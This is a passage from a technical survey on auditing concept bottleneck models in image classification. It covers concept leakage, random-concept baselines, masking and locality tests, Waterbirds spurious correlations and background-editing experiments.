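A post-hoc CBM can learn its concept vectors from a separate labelled dataset, and then the concern is whether the concepts still work on the new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the new task. They train a simple classifier on the backbone's features to tell which dataset an image comes from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence between the datasets is

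$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The larger the divergence, the less a concept's accuracy on the old dataset guarantees about its accuracy on the new one. On Elements, concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on the patterns and 77% on the task images. The learned classifier reached 1.00, but the fixed one reached 0.21.

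The divergence correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9 on Elements, and at above 0.85 when the researchers paired the bird photographs with Broden, a general dataset of labelled concepts. The bird result rests on only four combinations of the two datasets, two of which pair a dataset with itself. The divergence can also be high when concept accuracy has not fallen, because two datasets may differ in ways that don't affect the concepts, such as image sharpness. A high divergence is therefore a reason to label some images from the new task and check whether the concepts have failed.

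### Hiding the concept and watching the score

A concept score can have a high AUROC without depending on the part of the image that the concept describes. For example, if birds with white tails tend to have white breasts, a model can predict tail colour from the breast. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can predict one of them with low error using only the others. They test for this by altering one region of an image and measuring how much each concept score changes.

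In their masking test, let $g_j(x)$ be the score for concept $j$ and $M_i(x)$ the image with the region of concept $i$ hidden. The relevant change is

$$|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)|,$$

which should be large when the score depends on its own region. The irrelevant change is the average of

$$|g_j(M_i(x)) - g_j(x)|$$

over concepts $i$ whose regions don't overlap with that of $j$, and it should be close to zero. The researchers tried this on artificial images of triangles and squares, on the bird photographs and on COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

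| Model and images | Change when hiding the concept's own region | Change when hiding another concept's region |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Human-labelled CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Human-labelled CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |

On the artificial shapes, the model behaves as it should. On the birds, hiding the tail changes the score of a tail concept barely more than hiding another part does. For Label-free CBM, the difference of 0.001 is no larger than the variation between training runs. Its scores change less than the human-labelled model's in both columns, but the two models' scores may be on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. For the human-labelled model, filling the hidden region with the average colour instead of black gave similar results, as did varying the patch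 size. Even large patches over the tail barely changed confident predictions about its colour.

The training labels probably explain some of this. When every photograph of a species is given the same attribute labels, a model has to infer the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird to match them. Raman and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that some tails are out of view. In COCO, where the labels record which objects are in each picture, the two changes differ more. Label-free CBM learns from CLIP's scores instead of these labels, so its failure needs a different explanation. CLIP's weak response to visible parts is an obvious candidate.

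Two other tests from the same work are less useful for an audit. In one, an algorithm alters everything outside a concept's region to change the score as much as possible. Raman and colleagues call the result "locality leakage", although it isn't leakage of label information. On the artificial shapes, the seven-layer model that did so well in the masking test scored 1.000, the worst possible result, even though the shapes' positions were independent and gave it no correlation to exploit. The test shows that some pattern of pixels can fool the model, but a user may never encounter one.

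The remaining test uses only real images. It compares photographs in which a concept has the same true value and records the largest difference between their scores for that concept. The difference shrank when the training data contained more combinations of concepts, because the model could no longer reliably predict one concept from another. Training images for a concept layer should therefore include unusual combinations, such as lakes without boats and boats on trailers. Because the test records only the largest difference, a single mislabelled photograph can determine the result.

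Unlike the comparison by Kazmierczak and colleagues, masking keeps the framing constant. But the black patch is itself unusual and may change a score for that reason alone, so an auditor should always also mask an unrelated region of about the same size.

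## Why accuracy stays high when the concepts are meaningless

On Elements, a dataset of synthetic shapes, bottlenecks with badly wrong concept scores still classified nearly every image correctly. Linear algebra explains most of this. A concept layer with enough outputs passes on nearly all the information in the backbone's features, whatever the outputs are named. Because of this leakage, the final layer can classify images almost as well as it could without any concepts. Accuracy can also mislead when every concept score is correct, because the training photographs may pair a label with something irrelevant to it. If most photographs of ducks show a lake, a correct score for "water" helps to identify a duck.

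### Two linear layers make one

In Label-free CBM, the concept layer multiplies the backbone's features $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ with one row per concept. Standardising then subtracts the means $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviations, here written as a diagonal matrix $D$. The final layer applies the weights $W_F$ and adds the constants $b$. The class totals are therefore

$$b + W_F D^{-1}\big(W_c f(x) - \mu\big) = W f(x) + b', \qquad W = W_F D^{-1} W_c.$$

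The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the features, and the concepts no longer appear in it. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and also find it in post-hoc CBM and VLG-CBM. It applies to LaBo too, because a CLIP score is linear in the normalised image embedding. However, LaBo's positive weights restrict which classifiers it can form.

Two features are enough to show what happens. Suppose the best classifier for some task computes $2f_1 - f_2$, and the vocabulary consists of two random strings, "yeoxs" and "tihgu". The score for "yeoxs" happens to be $f_1 + f_2$ and the score for "tihgu" happens to be $f_1 - f_2$. A final layer with weights 0.5 and 1.5 gives

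$$0.5\,(f_1 + f_2) + 1.5\,(f_1 - f_2) = 2f_1 - f_2,$$

which is the best classifier exactly. The explanation would report that the image belongs to its class largely because of "tihgu".

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant, but this is true only if there are enough concepts and the final layer can use them freely. With fewer concepts than features, some information about the image is lost, and a sparse final layer can't form every combination of concept scores. Redundancy also doesn't mean the concept scores are wrong. A linear concept layer could measure every concept perfectly and still be combined with the final layer into a single matrix. It would have the same accuracy as a meaningless layer that preserves the same information, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether the concept scores are meaningful.

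### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava and colleagues proved how closely a classifier on random concepts can match one on the features themselves. Let the backbone have $d$ features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is the variance in the direction where the features vary most. Draw every entry of the $k \times d$ matrix $W_c$ independently from a standard normal distribution, so that the $k$ "concepts" are random directions. Now take any linear score $w^\top f + b$ and approximate it as well as possible with a linear function of the random concepts, $\tilde{w}^\top W_c f + \tilde{b}$. The expected squared error satisfies

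$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & k < d,\\[4pt] 0, & k \ge d.\end{cases}$$

The proof first sets $\tilde{b}$ so that the two scores have the same mean. The remaining error is the variance of $(w - W_c^\top \tilde{w})^\top f$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - W_c^\top \tilde{w}\rVert^2$. Since $W_c^\top \tilde{w}$ can be any linear combination of the $k$ random directions, this bound is smallest when $W_c^\top \tilde{w}$ is the projection of $w$ onto their span. The difference is then the part of $w$ outside the span. Because the span is equally likely to have any orientation, the projection has on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, which leaves $1 - k/d$ outside. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the random directions span the whole feature space with probability 1, so the error can be reduced to zero.

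ResNet-18, a common backbone for the bird dataset, has 512 features. The error is at most $0.75\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ with 128 random concepts and $0.5\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ with 256, and it is zero with 512. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ equals the variance of the original score, so 256 random concepts capture half of that variance on average. With several classes, the total error is the sum of the errors in each class's score. A prediction changes only if these errors are large enough to give a different class the highest score.

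For real backbones, the bound may be too loose to be useful when $k$ is below $d$. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ can be many times the variance of the score, and a classifier that ignores the concepts and always outputs the mean would already do better than the bound requires. The result for $k \ge d$ doesn't have this weakness, and it holds for any $d$ linearly independent concept directions, whether or not they are random. Label-free CBM's ImageNet model had more than 4,000 concepts, and its ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features, so $k$ exceeds $d$.

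The theorem also assumes that the final layer can use all the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested random layers under stricter conditions, limiting each class to between 5 and 30 concepts on average. On the bird dataset, a random layer with 512 outputs reached 73.44% accuracy, averaged over six such limits, compared with 69.11% for Label-free CBM and 75.82% for VLG-CBM. The backbone had already learned to recognise these species, so even random combinations of its features contained a lot of information about the label. Random layers did worse on the other datasets. On ImageNet, a random layer with 4,096 outputs reached 61.97%, compared with 67.92% for Label-free CBM. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at a fixed, small number of concepts per class.

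### Features that fill only part of the space

Schmalwasser and colleagues extended the theory to features that don't use all their dimensions. A backbone may output 512 numbers per image, but the numbers vary together, and earlier measurements suggest that the feature vectors lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

Their simplest case is a flat surface, where all feature vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis $U$. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pf)$, where $P$ is a random $K \times d$ matrix and $\sigma$ is a function with an inverse, such as tanh. If $K \ge m$, the original features follow exactly from the scores:

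$$f = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by $PU$. If the features of a 512-dimensional backbone lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts would be enough for perfect recovery. For the same 50 concepts, the bound of Srivastava and colleagues still allows an error of $0.90\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The use of tanh also shows that a non-linear function doesn't by itself stop the features from passing through, as long as the classifier is flexible enough to undo it.

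For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known result about random projections. With probability $1-p$, all distances between points on the surface survive to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ if the number of concepts is of the order

$$K = C\,\frac{m}{\epsilon^{2}}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{dVR}{\tau\epsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant whose value is unknown, $V$ is the volume of the surface, $1/\tau$ limits how sharply the surface curves, and $R$ describes how regularly a set of points can cover it. The number of concepts grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. This result is weaker than the one for the flat case. The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ is already 100 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the number of concepts required can easily exceed the number of backbone features. Recovering the features from a curved surface may also take a more flexible classifier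 than the linear final layer of most bottlenecks.

Schmalwasser and colleagues froze layers of random directions, trained only a sparse linear classifier on top, and increased the number of directions step by step. On birds, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, accuracy approached that of a model without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same size. They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random scores. Its error fell as the number of directions grew, which is direct evidence that the scores preserve the features.

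### What a ReLU changes

Tapli and colleagues tested real and meaningless vocabularies on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 backbone. A linear classifier on the backbone's features reached 91.30% accuracy. Their linear CBMs stayed above 85% with terms from Roman law and with 2,500 random strings, which outnumber the backbone's features.

They then made the concept layer non-linear with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The abstract places the new layer between the concept activations and the classifier, but in the method and the experiments the ReLU comes earlier, between two linear layers that together compute the concept scores:

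$$\hat{c}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big).$$

With the ReLU added, replacing the relevant phrases with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. Results with random strings also varied more between training runs. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space.

The experiment does show that accuracy now depends on the vocabulary, so low accuracy is a better warning that the vocabulary is nonsensical. But most of the accuracy still didn't require meaningful concepts. The ReLU model's accuracy was about 85% with relevant phrases and about 60% with random strings, on a task where guessing gets 1%.

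The algebra explains how this is possible. The final layer is linear, and so is the last step of the concept layer, so the two still collapse:

$$W_F\,\hat{c}(x) = (W_F W_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big).$$

The model is a linear classifier on the hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 f(x))$, so the concepts again drop out of the formula, this time one layer later. The hidden units differ from the backbone's features because they are trained to reproduce the VLM's scores for the vocabulary. Units trained on scores for random strings probably retain less information about the classes, which would explain the drop in accuracy even if the model doesn't rely on what the phrases mean.

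If we shuffle the concept names in a trained ReLU model with a good vocabulary, so that "bus" becomes "overcast sky" and "overcast sky" becomes "parked cars", most of the explanations become false. Every activation, weight and prediction stays the same, so the accuracy does too. Accuracy can therefore reveal that a set of scores contains too little information, but not that the scores have the wrong names. Koh and colleagues' original CBMs had non-linear concept predictors. In Debole and colleagues' tests, a CBM with human labels still leaked on faces.

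The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the phrases are relevant. Distillation recovers some of this loss but raises a further doubt. Tapli and colleagues tested it on ImageNet100, training the bottleneck to imitate the outputs of a second model, the teacher.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The teacher is a linear classifier on the backbone's features and uses no concepts. Training the final layer to imitate it rewards using any information in the scores that helps reproduce the teacher's outputs, whether or not it relates to the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't examined the distilled models for leakage, meaning label information encoded outside the named concepts, and that future work must do so. The ReLU model in their comparison of vocabularies was also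 distilled, so leakage may also affect their main evidence. Repeating the comparison without distillation would show how much of the remaining 60% comes from the teacher.

### Leakage with correct concepts

Leakage can occur without random strings or a linear concept layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the training objective. The loss rewards each concept score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. In a milder case, the scores for "is a three" and "is a four" help to tell a nine from an eight.

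To measure this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties of the images from the concept list. One of their datasets, MPI3D, shows objects held by a robot arm. The label was the object's shape, and the concepts were properties such as its colour and size, which are little help in predicting shape. The withheld properties included position along the horizontal axis. Every model they tested predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The standard CBM predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy, while two designs that place a bottleneck after the concept scores reached 24.2%. Since the concepts were equally accurate in all the models, the 76-point difference must come from information beyond the concepts.

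They also measured how much information the scores contain about the withheld properties. One classifier predicted a withheld property from the true concepts alone, and another from the true concepts and the model's scores. If the scores contained only the concepts, the second classifier would do no better. On MPI3D, a CBM's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the withheld property relevant to the label, compared with 35.0% for the internal representation of a standard network. On birds, where they withheld 15 groups of attributes, the figure was 3.8% for both. The scores even removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position in MPI3D, a property unrelated to the label.

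Their remedy adds a penalty for any variation in a score that the concept doesn't explain. For yes-or-no concepts, and leaving out constant factors, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \gamma\sum_j \big(r_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and -3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to the scores during training, which makes small differences harder to use. A large $\gamma$ pushes all red beaks towards the same score, so little room remains for other information.

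The penalty worked well on the synthetic images but much less well on photographs. The table compares the standard CBM with one using the strongest penalty. "Extra information" is the average proportional reduction in uncertainty about withheld properties related to the label.

| Dataset | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, penalty | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
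| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The fall in accuracy to 24.9% on MPI3D is intended, because the concepts contain little information about shape. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult on varied images.

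The method also needs concept labels. If a VLM supplies them, the penalty pulls the scores towards the VLM's answers, including its mistakes. For example, if the labels mark every lake as having a boat, the model's "boat" scores would match the labels closely but be wrong for lakes without boats.

Another option is to replace each score with a yes or no before the final layer. This discards the small differences between scores, but a long, meaningless vocabulary can still give the final layer enough information to tell the classes apart. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 100 classes, and 2,500 random strings provide 2,500.

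An auditor therefore has to test for correct concept scores and leakage separately. On Elements, a concept layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on true labels from the task got every concept right. Its final layer scored 0.556 on a published leakage measure, higher than the 0.411 for a layer trained on abstract patterns, which got only 77% of the concepts right. The order was reversed on a second measure, based on mutual information (0.0040 for the layer trained on true labels and 0.0048 for the other), so it is unclear which layer leaked more. Both measures were above zero for the layer with perfect concepts.

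### Waterbirds and correlation in the data

A concept score can be correct, contain no extra information, and still lead to predictions for the wrong reason. The standard test for this is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It consists of bird photographs from CUB placed on water or land backgrounds from the scene dataset Places. Each image is labeled "waterbird" or "landbird", so the combinations of label and background give four groups. Most of the 4,795 training images show the bird on its usual background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

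A standard network classified all the training images correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the dataset's own test set has a different imbalance from its training set, so average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable.

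A CBM trained on such data gives a correct "water" concept a large weight because the concept predicts the label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and a CBM scores two concepts on them without errors. The two concepts are independent within each class.

| Concept | Waterbirds with it | Landbirds with it | Best weight for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 95% | 5% | 5.89 |
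| long bill | 70% | 20% | 2.23 |

The weights come from a logistic classifier with a constant of -3.93, which predicts "waterbird" when the total is above zero. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the concept's odds among waterbirds to its odds among landbirds. For "water", that is $\ln(19) - \ln(1/19) = 5.89$. A long-billed waterbird on land has a total of about -1.7, so the model classifies it as a landbird. A landbird without a long bill has a total of 1.96 over water, so the model classifies it as a waterbird. The background decides every prediction, so the model is right 95% of the time overall but misclassifies every waterbird on land.

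The explanation in this case is accurate because it shows a large contribution from "water", the photograph contains water, and the prediction depends on it. The fault is in the training data, and a reader who sees the contribution can recognise this problem.

### Why the remedies differ

Retraining the final layer on true concept values shows which problem a model has. In the MPI3D experiment, retraining would eliminate the high accuracy, because that accuracy depended on information the true concept values don't contain. In the invented bird example, nothing would change, including the weight of 5.89 on "water", because the scores already equal the true values.

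Remedies for leakage therefore don't correct a shortcut in the data. A penalty on extra information leaves a correct "water" score unchanged. Limiting the number of concepts can increase reliance on the shortcut. With only one concept, the model in the example would use "water", which is right 95% of the time, rather than "long bill", which is right 75% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary networks. A strong penalty on weight size reduced a standard network's accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%, and stopping training early reduced it to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases because the training images these networks could no longer fit were the rare ones.

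Correcting a shortcut means changing the data, the objective or the concepts that the final layer may use. If half of each kind of bird appeared over water, the best weight on "water" would be zero. Where new photographs aren't available, Sagawa and colleagues change the objective to minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

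where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Combined with a strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, and with early stopping to 86.0%. It requires a group label for every training image. In a CBM, a reliable "water" score could supply those labels.

High worst-group accuracy may not carry over to other images from the same group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, and most of the methods it compared then had notably lower worst-group accuracy. It also tested on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so results on the original may partly reflect labelling errors.

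These remedies do not reduce leakage. Balancing a set of bird photographs removes the correlation between background and species, but a model whose concepts are 2,500 random strings would still classify the birds well, and its explanations would be meaningless.

The simplest way to remove the shortcut is to delete "water" from the vocabulary. In the invented example, this lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 75% but raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0% to 70%. Koh and colleagues likewise found that bottlenecks trained on the right concepts can be more robust to changes in the images.

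But deleting a concept works only if the other concepts don't carry the same information. In Kim and colleagues' post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds, even the scores for the birds' own attributes revealed the background. Removing "water" from such a model can make the explanation more misleading, because the prediction may still depend on the background even though no concept in the chart refers to it.

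## Testing whether an irrelevant concept drives a prediction

An irrelevant concept does no harm if the classifier gives it hardly any weight. To find out whether it matters, an auditor can change the concept's activation, or change the image, and see whether the label changes too. Changing an activation requires only the stored activations and the weights of the final layer. But it shows how the label depends on the "overcast sky" activation, which may differ from how the label depends on the sky in the image. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most effort.

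| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contributions | Activations and weights | The concept favours the predicted class |
| Set one activation to its average | Activations and weights | The label depends on this activation |
| Remove the top concepts | Activations and weights | The label depends on these activations together |
| Replace the vocabulary | A second training run | Performance depends on which phrases are on the list |
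| Edit the image | An image editor, and people to check the edits | The label depends on what the edit changed |
| Compare subgroups | Test images with known backgrounds | The model does worse on some combinations of label and background |

### Reading the contributions

A large bar for the winning class doesn't always matter, because the concept may support another class just as strongly. What decides between classes $k$ and $l$, apart from their constants, is the difference

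$$(w_{kj} - w_{lj})\,a_j(x),$$

added up over the concepts. In the invented street example, the differences in favour of "bus station" over "car park" are 0.16 for "bus", 0.30 for "passenger shelter", -1.35 for "parked cars" and 1.44 for "overcast sky". They add up to the final gap of 0.55. If "overcast sky" had a weight of 0.7 for both classes, it would still have the longest bar in the chart for "bus station", but it would have no effect on the choice.

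Most charts show only a few concepts and combine the rest into a single bar. To test whether five concepts are enough, Srivastava and colleagues kept the five weights with the largest magnitude for each class in the bird dataset, set the others to zero, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
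| LM4CV | 98.34% |

LM4CV is a bottleneck with a short vocabulary in which every class uses every concept. Keeping only its five largest weights preserves almost none of its original decisions. The reduced model disagrees with the full one about as often as two unrelated classifiers would, which is about 99.5% of the time with 200 species. In Label-free CBM, the concepts outside the top five changed the prediction for about half of the birds. An explanation that lists five concepts may therefore be accurate but omit the concepts that decided the label.

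The percentages only roughly indicate how much a chart omits, because a chart lists the largest contributions for one photograph, whereas the test kept the largest weights for each class. A concept with a modest weight and an extreme activation would appear in the chart but be pruned in the test.

VLG-CBM's result follows largely from how Srivastava and colleagues trained it. They limited its number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

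$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{w_{kj}\neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With an NEC of 5, pruning to five weights removes very little. The other three models had no such limit, so the comparison demonstrates the benefit of a sparse final layer, and says little about which model has better concepts.

A short list of concepts can also account for a prediction completely and still be meaningless. At an NEC of 5 on the bird dataset, a layer of random directions reached 68.91% accuracy, well above Label-free CBM's 53.51% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.79%. The random layer would presumably pass the pruning test too. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a low NEC controls leakage because it makes random concepts much less accurate. This holds on ImageNet, where the random layer's accuracy fell to 41.49%, but the bird result is a clear exception.

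### Setting a concept to its average

In the street example, setting "overcast sky" to zero changes the label to "car park". An auditor can repeat this for every photograph in a test set and report how often the label changes. Each photograph requires only one subtraction per class.

But zero stands for an average score, not for absence. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction $p$ of the training images and its raw score is a perfect yes or no. After standardising, the two possible activations are

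$$a_{\text{present}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad a_{\text{absent}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For a concept in 2% of the images, the activation for "absent" is -0.14, so zero is a good substitute. For a concept in 90% of the images, the activation for "absent" is -3. Images that have the concept have an activation of only 0.33, so setting it to zero barely changes it. For common concepts, a better substitute is the average activation on a sample of images that people have labelled as lacking the concept.

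Near-duplicates in long vocabularies are a bigger problem. If the street model had three phrases, "overcast sky", "grey clouds" and "dull weather", that shared the original contribution equally, each would add 0.48 to the gap between the classes. Removing any one of them would leave "bus station" ahead by 0.07, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the weather doesn't matter. Removing two would flip the label. The auditor should therefore group phrases with similar meanings and remove each group as a whole.

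### Removing the top concepts

The same subtraction can test a whole explanation. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, applied it to EZPC, a method that rewrites CLIP's matching of images to class names as a sum over concepts. EZPC learns a matrix that turns the image embedding into concept scores $c_x$ and the embedding of class name $k$ into concept scores $c_k$. The class score is

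$$f(x,k) = \sum_j c_x^{(j)}\,c_k^{(j)}.$$

Each product is like a contribution, except that the class name's concept score replaces the learned weight. The vocabulary was the 4,751 phrases GPT-3 wrote for Label-free CBM's ImageNet model. Using images from 100 ImageNet classes, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the largest products from the class score and recorded how far the score fell on average and what share of predictions changed.

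| Concepts removed | Average fall in class score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |

Removing ten random concepts changed 1.4% of predictions. The score falls by the sum of the products subtracted, so the steady fall that Ozdemir and colleagues regard as evidence of faithful explanations must occur as long as those products are positive. The changed predictions are more informative, because they depend on how far ahead the winning class was. They still need careful interpretation, since the formula subtracts from a single class score and doesn't specify whether the rival classes lose the same concepts.

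The difference between top and random concepts does not rule out spurious correlations, although Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that it does. In the street example, "overcast sky" is harmful because it would rank first and removing it would flip the label. Their own explanations have similar problems. For images of the class "sea", the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard that weren't pictured, and for the cardinal, a red bird, they included "a pack of dholes".

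Removing all ten concepts listed in the explanation left 83.1% of predictions unchanged. An average image activated 490 concepts above a small threshold, so the remaining concepts usually had enough information to determine the label. This agrees with the pruning test on birds, although that test checked whether the listed concepts are sufficient rather than necessary.

The concepts' names may also no longer fit after training. The cosine similarity between a concept's trained direction and CLIP's embedding of its phrase averaged 0.651, which Ozdemir and colleagues describe as high. But before training, the embeddings of two different phrases already had an average similarity of 0.692. Checking whether a direction still matches its phrase would also require comparing it with the other phrases.

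### Replacing the vocabulary

Replacing the whole vocabulary with nonsense and retraining is a useful check on accuracy claims, since a linear bottleneck may lose only a few points of accuracy. This test can't show whether a particular concept matters. To test weather concepts, for example, an auditor could replace only the weather phrases, retrain, and test the new model on photographs with unusual weather.

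Other phrases may compensate when one is removed. When Ozdemir and colleagues kept a random 1,000 of their 4,751 phrases, EZPC gave the same label as CLIP for 89.1% of images, compared with 92.9% for the full list. Removing nearly four-fifths of the phrases reduced agreement only slightly, so few individual phrases can be essential. With 250 phrases, agreement fell to 69.1%.

A milder swap changes the wording of concepts but keeps their meaning. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried this in *DRIVE* on DCG, a driving model that uses CLIP to compare video frames with descriptions of road conditions, traffic and weather, then predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. When they replaced 10% of the descriptions with synonyms and retrained the model, only 29.5% of the top concepts stayed the same on average. An explanation that depended on meaning should have changed much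 less. However, the paper doesn't report how much the top concepts change when the model is retrained on the original descriptions, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of the result.

### Changing only the background

The auditor needs pairs of images that differ only in the sky, or more generally in the background, because no calculation on stored activations can show what the model would do if the sky were different.

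In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) built COVAR, a set of such images, to test CLIP itself. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. Adding eleven variants of each image, with changes such as a new viewpoint or a smaller object, brought the total to 396,000. When CLIP ViT-B/16 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, the new backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 23.78% on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (streamside birds).

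The editing may account for some of this. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that 41 people gave the edits an average rating of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object, but people may overlook traces of editing that affect a network. A better control would edit each photograph in the same way but give the object another background typical of its class.

To find out which part of an image produced an error, Agarwal and colleagues developed a masking method. It sorts CLIP's embeddings of small image patches into seven clusters of similar patches. For each cluster $m$, it blocks the flow of information from those patches to the final image embedding and measures how much the CLIP score for a class falls, from $s$ to $s_m$. The importance of the cluster is its share of the total:

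$$\omega_m = \frac{s - s_m}{\sum_{n}(s - s_n)}.$$

These values form a map of the regions that supported the predicted class. If the map matches the background better than it matches the object, the error counts as background-driven. By this measure, the background drove 15.6% of CLIP's errors on the images with new backgrounds, compared with 6.7% on an earlier set of animal photographs. Confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, accounted for 43.7%.

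CLIP got 47.8% of the edited images wrong, so background-driven errors affected only about 7.5% of all images, far less than the fall in accuracy. Editing traces may be one reason for the gap. Another is that the map shows which region supported the wrong answer. When the stream is removed, CLIP may classify a water ouzel as another small bird. The map would then highlight the bird, and the error would count as confusion between similar classes, even though CLIP might have been right with the stream present. The share of background-driven errors can therefore understate how much a model relies on the background.

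The share also depends on how many other errors a model makes. It ranged from 19.8% to 36.0% for the four SigLIP 2 models among the 18 compared, and from 14.0% to 17.1% for OpenAI's four original CLIP models. But one of these SigLIP 2 models made so many fewer errors that background-driven ones affected 7.1% of all images, about the same as for CLIP ViT-B/16. Shrinking the object had a larger effect, raising the share to 33.9% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and to 50.7% for the worst model. In one example, a model labeled an elephant on a railway track a "freight car" once the elephant took up less of the picture.

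When testing a bottleneck with edited images, an auditor should record the concept activations as well as the label. For example, the auditor might turn a clear sky grey. If the "overcast sky" activation rises and the label changes, the model probably relies on the weather, and the explanation shows this. If the label changes but the activation doesn't, other concepts carry the information about the sky. If the activation was already high under the clear sky and doesn't change, it is responding to something else in the picture.

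### Adding an object

Editing can also add an irrelevant concept. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) searched the weights of an ImageNet classifier for concepts to add. They started each class's weights at CLIP's embedding of the class name, trained them on ImageNet, and looked for phrases that were unrelated to any class but close to one class's trained weights. For example, "firemen" was close to "fire truck". They then generated 1,000 images for each prompt and checked them by hand.

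| Prompt | Correct class | Class suggested by the added object |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Shrimp and pasta near the dog | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

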